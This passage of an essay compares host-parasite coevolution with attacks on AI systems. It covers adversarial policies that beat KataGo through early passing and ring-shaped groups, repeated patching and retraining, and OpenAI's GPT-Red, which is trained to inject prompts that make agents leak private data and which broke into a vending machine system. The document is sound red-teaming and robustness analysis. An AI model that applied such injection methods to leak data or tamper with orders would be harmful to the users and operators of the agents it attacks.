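| Host with both resistance alleles | Parasite 0, host 0.81 | Parasite 0.25, host 0.71 |

When the broad parasite is common, resistance doesn't stop it, and hosts without resistance do better (0.88 against 0.71), so resistance declines. Once most hosts lack resistance, the narrow parasite multiplies four times as fast as the broad one and replaces it. Resistant hosts now do better (0.81 against 0.50), so resistance spreads again. Only the broad parasite can infect resistant hosts, so it returns and the cycle starts over. This becomes a cycle instead of an arms race because the broad parasite multiplies more slowly than the narrow one when most hosts lack resistance.

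Matching-alleles models tend to give fluctuating selection and gene-for-gene models tend to give an arms race, but this is not a strict rule. Agrawal and Lively treated the two models as ends of a scale and found strong cycles across most of it, with cycles taking roughly twice as long near the gene-for-gene end. When they removed the costs, the pure gene-for-gene model stopped cycling and resistance spread to every host, but even a small step towards matching alleles brought the cycles back. Engelstadter (2015) found that the number of genes also matters. When a single host gene decided infection, only versions of matching alleles gave lasting cycles, but with two genes many other models did as well.

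Buckingham and Ashby reviewed 219 theoretical papers and reached a similar view. Models in which every parasite is a narrow specialist tend to produce rapid cycles. Models in which some parasites infect more host types than others can produce slow cycles, rapid cycles, or a stable mix of types. Many models, including Agrawal and Lively's, leave out changes in the number of hosts and parasites. When theorists include these changes, cycles often weaken or die out.

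Jailbreaks seem to include both narrow and broad types. An attack developed on a small open-weight model and then used against commercial systems resembles a broad parasite. An input calculated from one model's weights may fail on every other model, just as a parasite in the matching-alleles model fails to infect any host type except the one it matches.

### A fixed host, generation by generation

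A simple calculation shows how fast a parasite can take advantage of a host that never changes. Suppose all hosts are of one type, H1, and two parasites infect them. P1 matches H1. P2 is a poorer fit but can still infect it. P1 starts as 1% of the parasites and leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as P2 in each generation. If p is P1's share now, its share one generation later is

1.5p / (1.5p + (1 − p))

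The arithmetic is easier with odds, the ratio of P1 to P2. The odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so after t generations they are

(1/99) × 1.5^t

A share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. P1 therefore gets there when 1.5^t = 99 × 99 = 9,801, which gives

t = ln 9,801 / ln 1.5 ≈ 22.7

P1 passes 99% in the 23rd generation.

| Generation | P1's share of parasites |
|---|---|
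| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 23 | 99% |

If P1 starts as one parasite in a million instead of one in a hundred, it needs 46 generations to reach 99%, only twice as long. The size of its growth advantage matters more than its starting share. If its growth is 1.1 times its rival's, P1 takes 97 generations to rise from 1% to 99%.

The calculation assumes that P1 already exists, which is the biological version of the premise that some input makes the model fail. If no parasite matches the host, the spread can't start until a mutation produces one, and that could take far longer than 23 generations. A rare parasite can also die out by chance before its advantage makes it common. The 99% is a share of the parasites and doesn't measure how many hosts are infected or how ill they are.

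### When the host responds

Now add a second host, H2, which P2 matches. Each parasite multiplies 1.5 times as fast on its own host as on the other. If h is H1's share of the hosts, P1's growth relative to P2's is

(1 + 0.5h) / (1.5 − 0.5h)

This is 1.5 when every host is H1, as before. It falls to 1 when the two hosts are equally common, and to 0.67 when every host is H2.

When H1 and P1 are both common, H1 hosts suffer worse infections, so the rare H2 hosts leave more offspring and H1's share begins to fall. P1 keeps spreading while H1 makes up more than half of the hosts, so it peaks when H1 falls to 50%. After that P2 has the advantage, but P1 remains more common for a while, so H2 keeps spreading until P2 is as common as P1. The same sequence then repeats with H2 and P2 as the common types. Throughout, the parasites lag the hosts by about a quarter of a cycle. *Antibiotic-driven escape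 of host in a parasite-induced Red Queen dynamics* calls this kind of coevolution "winnerless".

With the host fixed, there is a winner. P1 reaches 99% and stays there, because nothing ever makes it less useful to match H1.

### Testing attackers from one time against defenders from another

Biologists can seldom watch such a cycle directly, but they can sometimes reconstruct it with a *time-shift test*, which exposes hosts from earlier, the same and later times to parasites from one time. The test requires stored samples. For *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* (2021), for instance, Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues froze worms and their bacterial pathogens during an experiment and later paired early, middle and late samples in every combination.

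In *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (2008), Gandon, Buckling and colleagues predicted that after an arms race, infectivity should rise steadily from earlier to later parasites, so parasites from a host's future should infect it well and those from its past should infect it poorly.

Fluctuating selection leaves a wave. For a simple two-type cycle, and samples taken at single moments, their formula for average infectivity is

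1/2 + A × A′ × cos(C − 2πD/T)

Here D is how much later the parasites lived than the hosts, T is the length of a full cycle, and C is the parasites' lag, expressed as an angle (π/2 is a quarter of a cycle). A and A′ are the sizes of the swings in the two populations. Take swings of 0.3, so that each type's share moves between 20% and 80%, and a lag of a quarter-cycle:

| Parasites tested on a given host population | Average infectivity |
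|---|---|
| From a quarter-cycle earlier | 0.41 |
| From the same time | 0.50 |
| From a quarter-cycle later | 0.59 |
| From a half-cycle later | 0.50 |
| From three quarters of a cycle later | 0.41 |

The first three rows look like an arms race, with past parasites doing worst and future ones best. The wave shows only at longer gaps, so a short experiment can lead researchers to mistake this cycling for an arms race. The second row also shows how much a host population gains by responding. Parasites that lag by a quarter-cycle match contemporary hosts only half the time, no better than chance, whereas 99% of parasites match the fixed host in the worked example.

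If the parasites follow more closely, with a lag of less than a quarter-cycle, they can do better on hosts of their own time than on hosts from either the past or the future. An experiment shows this only if the time gap between the hosts and parasites it compares is suitable, because parasites from exactly one full cycle away would do just as well as current ones. Gandon and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret a study of water fleas and their parasites preserved in pond sediment, and inferred that the parasites had the greater capacity to evolve.

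Saved model weights don't change, so AI researchers could run the same test by trying attacks from different times on models from different times. FAR.AI in effect did part of this when it tried old jailbreaks on newer versions of DeepSeek and Grok, with mixed results. A full test would also try new attacks on old models.

### Speed, and the price of losing

According to Gandon and colleagues, short generations, strong selection on the parasite and a good supply of new variants all shorten a parasite's lag. The variants can come from mutation, the reshuffling of genes or migrants.

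Some parasites reproduce 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as their hosts, according to *The red tooth hypothesis* (2023). At the lower figure, 23 parasite generations take less than a quarter of one per cent of a host generation. Each host keeps the same genes for life, so a defence can keep pace with such a parasite only if it changes within the host's lifetime, as an immune system does.

The two sides may also differ in what they lose by failing. Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) that a strongly selected lineage may evolve faster than a weakly selected one. They called this the *life-dinner principle*, after a fable by Aesop in which the rabbit outruns the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Because a fox can lose a race and still breed later, while a rabbit cannot, they expected genes for losing such races to survive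 longer among foxes than among rabbits.

Theorists barely examined the principle for decades. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) modeled it mathematically and found that prey do not always gain the advantage. One reason is that a rare predator exerts little selection on its prey, since most prey never meet it, while the predator depends on catching them.

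It is not clear how the principle applies to parasites. A parasite that cannot infect anything usually leaves no offspring, whereas an infected host often survives and breeds, so selection would be stronger on the parasite, which would favour it. But Brockhurst and colleagues consider selection roughly equal on the two sides in most host-parasite pairs. If they are right, the parasite's main advantage is its short generations.

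A population of genetically identical members cannot evolve in response to selection, however strong, until mutation or migration introduces some variation. Similarly, an AI model's weights cannot adapt to attacks until the next release.

### How a parasite can fail to win

Brockhurst and colleagues describe several ways an arms race can end. One side may die out, or the two may settle into a stable balance. If extreme defences and weapons have large drawbacks, both sides may also give some of them up and later start again. The chemical defences of wild parsnip and the counter-defences of the webworm that eats it fit this last pattern. In the models that Buckingham and Ashby reviewed, the shape of the trade-offs also matters. When each further gain brings a larger drawback than the one before, a population is more likely to settle on a single type.

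Even a parasite that replaces its competitors may do limited damage. In Agrawal and Lively's example, only broad parasites can infect a fixed host with both resistance alleles, so they are bound to replace the narrow ones. But they reproduce at a quarter of the best possible rate, and infection reduces the host's fitness by 12.5% instead of 50%. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a jailbreak that works reliably but has to disguise the request so heavily that the answers are poor.

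### Predictions to test

The models make four predictions about a defender that stays the same, though each holds only under certain conditions:

1. **Parasites match a fixed, common host quickly.** If a parasite that infects the host well already exists, it should take over within tens of generations, after which infectivity should level off. A host that held out for hundreds of generations against a large and varied parasite population would need explaining.
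2. **Parasites that evolve on a fixed host become specialists.** They should get worse at infecting other hosts, either because a match with one host is a mismatch with the rest or because unused breadth is a waste. The gene-for-gene model allows an exception. A fixed host with every known resistance selects for the broadest parasites, even though it never changes.
3. **Arms races produce generalists.** Parasites that evolve against improving hosts should end up able to infect more types, including old ones, than parasites that evolve on a fixed host. If the same holds for AI, developers who keep improving their defences may also be training more versatile attackers. It would depend partly on whether breadth costs an attacker anything, which is much less clear for a jailbreak than for a fungus.
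4. **Costs and constraints can stop a parasite from winning.** Infectivity should level off short of complete success, or rise and fall, where further gains reduce the parasite's reproduction or where no available mutation overcomes the defence.

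## What happened when hosts or defences were held fixed

Biologists can hold a host fixed by freezing a stock of it and thawing a new batch for each round of infection, so that only the parasite evolves. When Masri, Branca and colleagues (2015), in *Host–Pathogen Coevolution*, tried this with a worm and a bacterium, more than half of the bacterial populations died out, even though in theory a parasite should do well against a host that can't evolve. None died out when the worms could evolve too.

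Like the worms from the freezer, every copy of a deployed AI model comes from the same saved original, whatever attacks earlier copies met.

### Worms from the freezer

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* feeds on bacteria, but if it swallows *Bacillus thuringiensis*, toxins from that species destroy the worm's gut cells. Both species survive freezing, and the team could separate them between rounds, so neither adapted to the other by accident.

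Masri and colleagues crossed 16 wild strains of the worm to get a varied population, then froze it in 200 portions of about 5,000 worms each. The worms in the fixed-host treatment therefore differed from one another, but the population never changed. The bacteria also began as a mixture, including five strains that each made up more than 1% of the total. The team ran five treatments, with ten populations in each, for 28 transfers over 14 weeks.

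| Treatment | Worms | Bacteria | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm control | Evolved | Harmless strain only | No significant gain in survival against the original bacteria |
| One-sided adaptation by the worm | Evolved | Thawed from the original stock each time | No significant gain in survival against the original bacteria |
| Coevolution | Evolved | Evolved | Worms survived the original bacteria better; bacteria stayed virulent and none of their populations died out |
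| One-sided adaptation by the bacterium | Thawed from the original stock each time | Evolved | More than half of the bacterial populations died out; infection load was highest |
| Bacterium control | None | Evolved | Bacteria lost their ability to kill worms |

Bacteria that evolved on fixed worms became good at multiplying inside a host, but many became worse at killing it.

Under coevolution, the bacteria seem to have led at first and the worms later. After 12 transfers, evolved worms died more often from the bacteria they had evolved with than from the original bacteria. Those bacteria also killed the evolved worms more often than the original worms. After 20 transfers both differences had reversed, although one was not statistically significant, and after 28 there was no clear difference.

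The worms gained resistance only when their opponent could change. *Enemies make you stronger* (Ahlawat, Arun and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result in fruit flies. After 20 generations, flies that had coevolved with a bacterium survived infection better than flies that had faced only the original bacterium, whether they were tested with the original or the evolved version. The evolving bacteria also killed more flies during the experiment, so stronger selection alone may explain the difference.

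### Why the bacteria died out

Genome sequencing showed that BT-679, a strain that was scarce at the start and carries genes for toxins that kill worms, had taken over almost all of the coevolving populations. Against the fixed worms, it had taken over about half of the populations by transfer 12. BT-22 or BT-50, which lack those toxins, had taken over the other half. All of the BT-679 populations survived to transfer 20, but some of the populations dominated by toxin-free strains had died out by then, and one more died out by transfer 28.

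Masri and colleagues explain this by dividing an infection into two stages. The bacteria first damage the worm's gut with toxins, then multiply in its weakened or dead body. Making toxins slows a strain's growth, so toxin-free strains have the advantage in the second stage, and they can feed on a worm that other strains have killed. With the original worms, the two stages seem to have mattered about equally, and chance decided which kind of strain took over. Where the toxin-free strains won, no toxin-making strains remained to damage the guts of the next batch of worms.

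Coevolving worms probably made the first stage harder by becoming more resistant, so making toxins still helped the bacteria more than it burdened them. The team found that a variant of BT-679 without the toxins lost its virulence, and that putting back either of two toxin genes restored most of it. The two-stage explanation, however, is an inference from which strains won.

### Only dead worms counted

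The extinctions also depended on how the team transferred the bacteria. Each time, the team collected bacteria only from dead worms, so a strain could thrive inside living worms and still leave nothing for the next round. "Extinct" here means that a population had stopped killing worms, whether or not it could still infect them.

Papkou and colleagues used the same two species but took bacteria from about 30 worms, dead or alive, in each population. With this method, virulence fell across the treatments. When tested on the original worms, bacteria that had evolved on a fixed host did not differ significantly from those that had coevolved. After 23 rounds on a fixed host, the bacteria were also not significantly better than their ancestors at competing inside it. Adaptation therefore started more slowly than the simple model in the previous section predicts, perhaps because the experiment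 began with a single strain and useful mutations had to arise first.

The transfer rule also affected how the worms evolved. Papkou and colleagues collected eggs from both dead and living mothers, and the worms evolved to carry more eggs and became less resistant to the original bacteria.

Malaria parasites in mice have died out for the opposite reason. In *Experimental evolution of Plasmodium yoelii in single and helminth-coinfected mice*, the populations that reached the highest numbers in the blood disappeared because their hosts died before the parasites could reach new ones. In mice with no other infection, virulence fell after these populations disappeared. Selection favours whatever gets a parasite into its next host, whether that means killing the current host or keeping it alive.

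Attackers can save a jailbreak that nobody is using, so they are unlikely to lose an ability the way the bacteria lost their toxins. The extinctions therefore give little reason to think a fixed model is safe.

### Viruses that must kill to reproduce

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, offer a cleaner test. A lytic phage has to kill a bacterial cell to reproduce, so it cannot easily live off the killing that other phages do. (There are exceptions. Hall, Harrison and Brockhurst (2013), in *Viral host-adaptation*, describe phages that exploit the genes of others infecting the same cell.)

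Zhang, Chu and Buckling (2021) got the reverse of Masri's result in *Overcoming the growth–infectivity trade‐off in a bacteriophage slows bacterial resistance evolution*. They grew a phage on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for twelve rounds of two days each. They gave eight phage populations a fresh supply of the original bacteria every round, and all eight survived. In another eight, they let the bacteria evolve too, and five of the phage populations died out.

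Phages also adapt to a host that stays the same. Hall and colleagues report that the phages tend to evolve faster growth until their growth rate levels off, much as the theory predicts. Separate populations often evolve the same mutations. If independent attackers also tend to find the same attacks on a fixed AI model, its developer may be able to anticipate many of them by attacking the model first.

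However, a fixed host does not seem to make phages more versatile. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, found that phages evolving on constant bacteria grew faster but could not infect a wider range of bacteria. Phages that coevolved with their bacteria could infect a wider range, and as a population they grew no more slowly than their ancestor. The theory predicted that parasites on a fixed host would get worse at infecting other hosts, but these phages did not.

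*Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues, 2010) found the difference in the phages' genes, using the same phage and bacterium. According to *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, the team added bacteria from frozen stock to purified phage in one treatment. In the other, it moved 1% of the mixed culture to a new flask every 48 hours, so both sides could evolve. The phage evolved far faster in the second treatment, especially in the genes it uses to infect bacteria, and its populations diverged much more from one another. According to Hall and colleagues, coevolution has in some cases doubled the rate of mutations that alter proteins.

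*Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens* (2011) explains how coevolving phages come to infect many kinds of bacteria. This takes several mutations, which phages acquire over repeated rounds as each new form of resistance favours the next mutation. Phages that adapted to an unchanging new host ended up with narrower host ranges. They were also less virulent at first, but caught up after more time on the same host. The results support the prediction that arms races produce generalists well, at least for phages.

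Versatility usually involves a trade-off, but a trade-off that holds on average may give a host little protection if even one parasite escapes it. Zhang and colleagues took one phage from each of their 32 surviving populations, including some from treatments that alternated between fixed and coevolving bacteria. They measured how fast each phage grew on the original bacteria and how many of 32 resistant strains it could infect. Phages with broader ranges tended to grow more slowly (a correlation of −0.62), but three did much better on the two measures combined than this pattern would suggest. Two of the three came from populations that had spent one round on fixed bacteria for every two rounds of coevolution. In ten trials each on fresh bacteria, one of these two wiped out the bacteria five times and the other three times. None of the other 30 phages ever did.

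### Passing a parasite from host to host

Serial passage is an older way of letting a parasite adapt to a host that does not evolve. Researchers transfer the parasite by hand from one host to the next, often in a species or strain that it does not normally infect. *Effects of an alternative host on the prevalence and intensity of infection*, drawing partly on the work of the biologist Dieter Ebert, reports that the parasite usually becomes more virulent in the new host and less well suited to others. Because researchers move the parasite themselves, a strain need not keep its host alive long enough to spread, so the fastest-growing strains outcompete the rest.

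Vaccine makers used this to weaken the measles virus, growing it in cells from chick embryos until it no longer caused measles in people.

Repeated passage does not always produce the usual outcome. In the same study, a bumblebee parasite infected fewer bees after passage through its main host, although it multiplied to higher numbers in the ones it did infect. Other researchers have seen a honeybee virus and a cucumber fungus grow milder with repeated passage.

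The diversity of the fixed hosts may explain some of the variation. In *Adaptation of a Chytrid Parasite to Its Cyanobacterial Host*, a fungal parasite got better within 200 days at spreading among hosts of a single type, but not among a mixture of types. In both cases it came to infect individual hosts more heavily. Masri's frozen worms were a varied population, which may have made them harder to adapt to than identical worms.

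### Worms that could only fertilise themselves

Some hosts are nearly fixed by their biology. Most *C. elegans* worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise their own eggs or mate with males (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017, *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*). A population that only self-fertilises cannot combine useful genes from different worms, so selection has much less variation to act on.

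Morran and colleagues (2011), in *Host-Parasite Coevolution Selects for Biparental Sex*, exposed worms to another harmful bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, and let the two evolve together. Populations that could only self-fertilise soon died out. Populations that mated with males survived, and where worms could reproduce either way, mating became more common. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts this outcome, though it may occur only when the parasite is very harmful, as Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*.

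Wild parasites can also adapt to hosts that clone themselves. Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016), in *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, had wild water fleas produce offspring both sexually and asexually, then exposed the offspring to parasites from the same year and from the following year. The later parasites multiplied better than the earlier ones in the asexual offspring, but not in the sexual offspring. The sexual offspring were also twice as resistant to the later parasites as the asexual offspring were.

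The self-fertilising worms had to replace their dead by reproducing, whereas Masri's team restocked its fixed worms from frozen stock. Copies of an AI model are even more uniform than the self-fertilising worms and as easy to replace as Masri's, so the model can keep failing for as long as its developer keeps it in service.

### Resistance that phages could not overcome

In many early experiments, bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews work with this outcome on phages of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Coevolution lasted for only half a cycle to one and a half cycles, where a cycle is new resistance in the bacteria followed by a phage that overcomes it. The resistant bacteria had generally altered the surface molecule to which the phage attaches.

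Later experiments with other phages and bacteria have produced arms races lasting several hundred bacterial generations, so phages are not always this limited. But a defence that removes something the parasite needs can last without further change. Keeping passwords out of a chatbot's instructions works for the same reason.

The number of changes a parasite must make at once also matters. In experiments described by Hall and colleagues, researchers exposed the original phage to bacteria that had become resistant during coevolution. The phage could evolve to infect them in one step only if this took relatively few mutations. Coevolving phages had overcome the same kinds of resistance gradually, as the bacteria acquired them.

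Susceptible hosts can help or hinder a parasite's adaptation to a resistant one. In another experiment that Hall and colleagues review, a phage evolved to infect a resistant host only when susceptible bacteria were also present, at between 0.1% and 1% of the resistant host's numbers. With fewer susceptible bacteria, the phages probably could not sustain a population large enough to produce the right mutants. With more, specialists outcompeted the phages that could infect both hosts, because those phages grew more slowly on each host than the specialists did.

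Attackers can practise on weakly defended AI models, but they may also find that a weak model already gives them what they want.

### Measles, influenza and drugs

The measles vaccine is a fixed defence that has worked for decades. The strains in use descend largely from a virus that researchers isolated in 1954, and they still protect against the measles viruses circulating today. Influenza vaccines, by contrast, go out of date so quickly that the World Health Organization reviews their composition twice a year.

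The difference seems to come from what the antibodies recognise. Timing cannot explain it, because both vaccines prepare the immune system before infection. Antibodies against influenza bind mostly to the outer part of one surface protein, which can change a great deal and still let the virus into cells. Antibodies against measles bind to several parts of the virus, and few of these can change without making it worse at infecting people. Hall and colleagues compare influenza's continual change to the coevolution of phages and bacteria.

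Pathogens overcome drugs much more often than they overcome vaccines. In 2017, the biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read gave two reasons. A vaccine usually acts before an infection takes hold, while a doctor usually prescribes a drug after the pathogen has multiplied. A vaccine also tends to provoke an immune response against many parts of the pathogen, while a drug may act on only one.

Some invented numbers show how much these two differences can matter. Suppose one pathogen in a million carries a mutation that defeats a particular line of defence.

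| Situation | Pathogens present | Lines of defence to escape | Expected number that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, established infection | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine with one target, new infection | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Drugs with three targets, established infection | 1 billion | 3 | 0.000000001 |

The drug with one target leaves about 1,000 survivors, which can then multiply. The vaccine also has only one target, but it meets an escape mutant in only about one in 1,000 infections. Adding targets helps even more, provided that no single mutation can defeat several of them and the pathogen must escape all of them at once. This is why doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs together.

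A pathogen that benefits from escaping one target can multiply and then acquire the next mutation. This is how phages overcame resistance that bacteria added gradually. Three defences introduced together may therefore outlast the same three introduced a year apart. An AI developer could likewise release several new filters at once, although waiting to do so would leave known jailbreaks working for longer.

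Layers of AI defences are also less independent than the example assumes. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request can work on that filter alone, then move on to the next. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search confidence scores, which had a similar effect because they rewarded attempts that partly escaped a defence. Developers can make layered defences harder to defeat by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request. Banning attackers early also helps, as a vaccine does by acting before pathogens multiply.

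A vaccine can also become less effective without any change in its target. In *The Evolutionary Consequences of Blood-Stage Vaccination on the Rodent Malaria Plasmodium chabaudi*, researchers passed a malaria parasite through 30 unvaccinated mice in turn, and it became more virulent. They then tested it in mice vaccinated with a single parasite protein, AMA-1. The vaccine controlled the evolved parasite less well than its ancestor, although the gene for AMA-1 was identical in both. The evolved parasite had never been exposed to the vaccine, so it had not adapted to it. Presumably it was just better at multiplying in mice. Similarly, more attacks could get past an AI filter that catches 99% of them if attackers learned to send a hundred times as many.

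## AI attackers and defenders trained against each other

AI researchers can also run coevolution experiments, by training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. They can save every version of both, as biologists freeze samples of worms and bacteria, and later test any attacker on any defender. They can hold one side fixed by no longer training it. Some of the most detailed experiments use the board game Go, where researchers have been attacking and repairing one program since 2022.

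### A Go program with a blind spot

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. KataGo then searches through possible continuations, and each position it adds to the search counts as one *visit*. With one visit per move, it relies on the network's initial output without looking ahead. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits per move. More visits make KataGo stronger and slower without changing its weights, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

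In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers through repeated games against a frozen KataGo. An attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output but could not read the weights. In biological terms, the attacker was a parasite adapting to a fixed host.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule about when it could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

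The team then trained another attacker against KataGo with the rule in place. This "cyclic" attacker exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of its own stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of a 50-game sample at ten million. Its training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

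The cyclic attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so it is an extreme specialist, as theory predicts for a parasite on a fixed host. People can copy its method, though. An expert player on the team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

### Patches and comebacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's training games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but researchers retrained it against the newer versions.

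| KataGo version | Cyclic attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the patch | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The 92% was presumably measured at a low number of visits. Against the December 2023 version, a retrained attacker's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

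The retrained attackers still used rings, in slightly different shapes. Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to the next attacker. Training on rings also did not help with unrelated weaknesses. Another attacker got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games that way at 512 visits.

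### Nine rounds of training

Wu was repairing KataGo while trying to preserve its normal strength. Tseng and colleagues put robustness first and ran nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, they trained the defender until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games or used up its budget.

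At 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. With at least 16 visits, defenders usually beat all the earlier attackers too. The attackers also beat the earlier defenders. By the usual criterion of a time-shift test, both sides were improving in an arms race.

The final defender was still easy to beat. The ninth attacker won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. The team also trained a new attacker from an early version of the original cyclic attacker, which had never met any of the first eight defenders. The new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of that defender's compute.

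The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat at 4,096 visits. The new attacker won only 4% of games at that level, and its progress had stalled after 1,401 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics chip working for a day). The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unpatched KataGo at the same level. A fixed program can therefore gain some protection by searching longer, but going from 512 to 4,096 visits requires eight times as much searching for every move.

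The compute percentages are shares of all the compute that went into the defender, presumably including KataGo's original training to play Go. But within the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. Blocking a known attack took much less compute than finding the next one, though the attacker still had enough compute to find it.

Some defenders had also looked better than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth did well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the ninth attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck, and that the three were no more robust than the last defender.

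### Why practice on rings did not teach KataGo about rings

The rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a human player, and someone who understands the attack can tell a novice how to avoid it. KataGo's defenders learned to handle the particular rings they had encountered, but their networks do not seem to have learned the general pattern.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had trained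 only against convolutional KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that practises only against itself is in effect training in a monoculture, where its opponents have the same blind spots it does and so don't exploit them.

Later work on Go has not settled the matter. Tseng and colleagues cite a network that combines both designs and handles cyclic positions better than a convolutional one, though it remains vulnerable. The KataGo web page *Extra Networks* mentions that training on blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* praises them for misreading complicated fights less often. But the weakness never came from a lack of ordinary playing strength, so a stronger network may well share it.

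Other games confirm that a program's skill does not guarantee its robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-game programs that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an attacker trained to beat them, although the researchers ran only one such attack per program. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, ordinary self-play did improve robustness. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an attacker earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of the program, but only about 0.25 against later ones.

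*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with a population of opponents made programs for a two-player game harder to exploit than training alone did. A new attacker still learned to beat each program more than half the time. OpenAI relied heavily on varied practice when it applied the same idea to language models.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it had trained to find prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent commercial models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. The training repeats this loop:

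1. The training system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where outside material enters the task, such as an email or a web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, revises them and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
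5. The defender does the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the job.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell as the defender learned to resist that approach, and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early and more elaborate ones later.

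The team also compared three kinds of attacker as training partners. One was a frozen language model instructed to attack, another was a frozen model that could also test draft attacks on the defender, and the third kept learning. Defenders that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust against attacks kept out of training. Biologists found that worms and fruit flies also gained more resistance when the bacteria attacking them could evolve.

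### What one opponent teaches an attacker

Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of a training run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, early or late. They had gained new skills without losing old ones, which they would have lost if attacks were merely falling in and out of use.

When only the attacker was trained, by contrast, it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on and worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a single style. Wallace and colleagues mention this without giving figures, but it fits the prediction that parasites on a fixed host become specialists. It also resembles the phage experiments, in which viruses that evolved on unchanging bacteria infected fewer kinds of bacteria than viruses that coevolved with their hosts.

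In early experiments, however, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks even when the single defender they faced was also learning. Adding more defenders, each robust in a different way, led the attacker to probe for the weakness of whichever one it faced. In one experiment, the attacker learned to tailor its attacks to the defender it faced even though all nine defenders were frozen, and some of these attacks failed on the other eight.

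In nature, variation within a host population and its evolution usually go together, but here they seem to have separate effects. Variety among the defenders kept the attacker's methods broad even when no defender was changing. The prediction about specialists therefore applies most clearly to a host that is both fixed and uniform, such as a single deployed model.

### GPT-5.6 and the 4% figure

OpenAI trained the full GPT-Red against its models up to GPT-5.5, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human experts in scenarios from a public contest. It also broke into the system running a vending machine at OpenAI's office, where it cut a price to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earliest GPT-5 models as on later ones.

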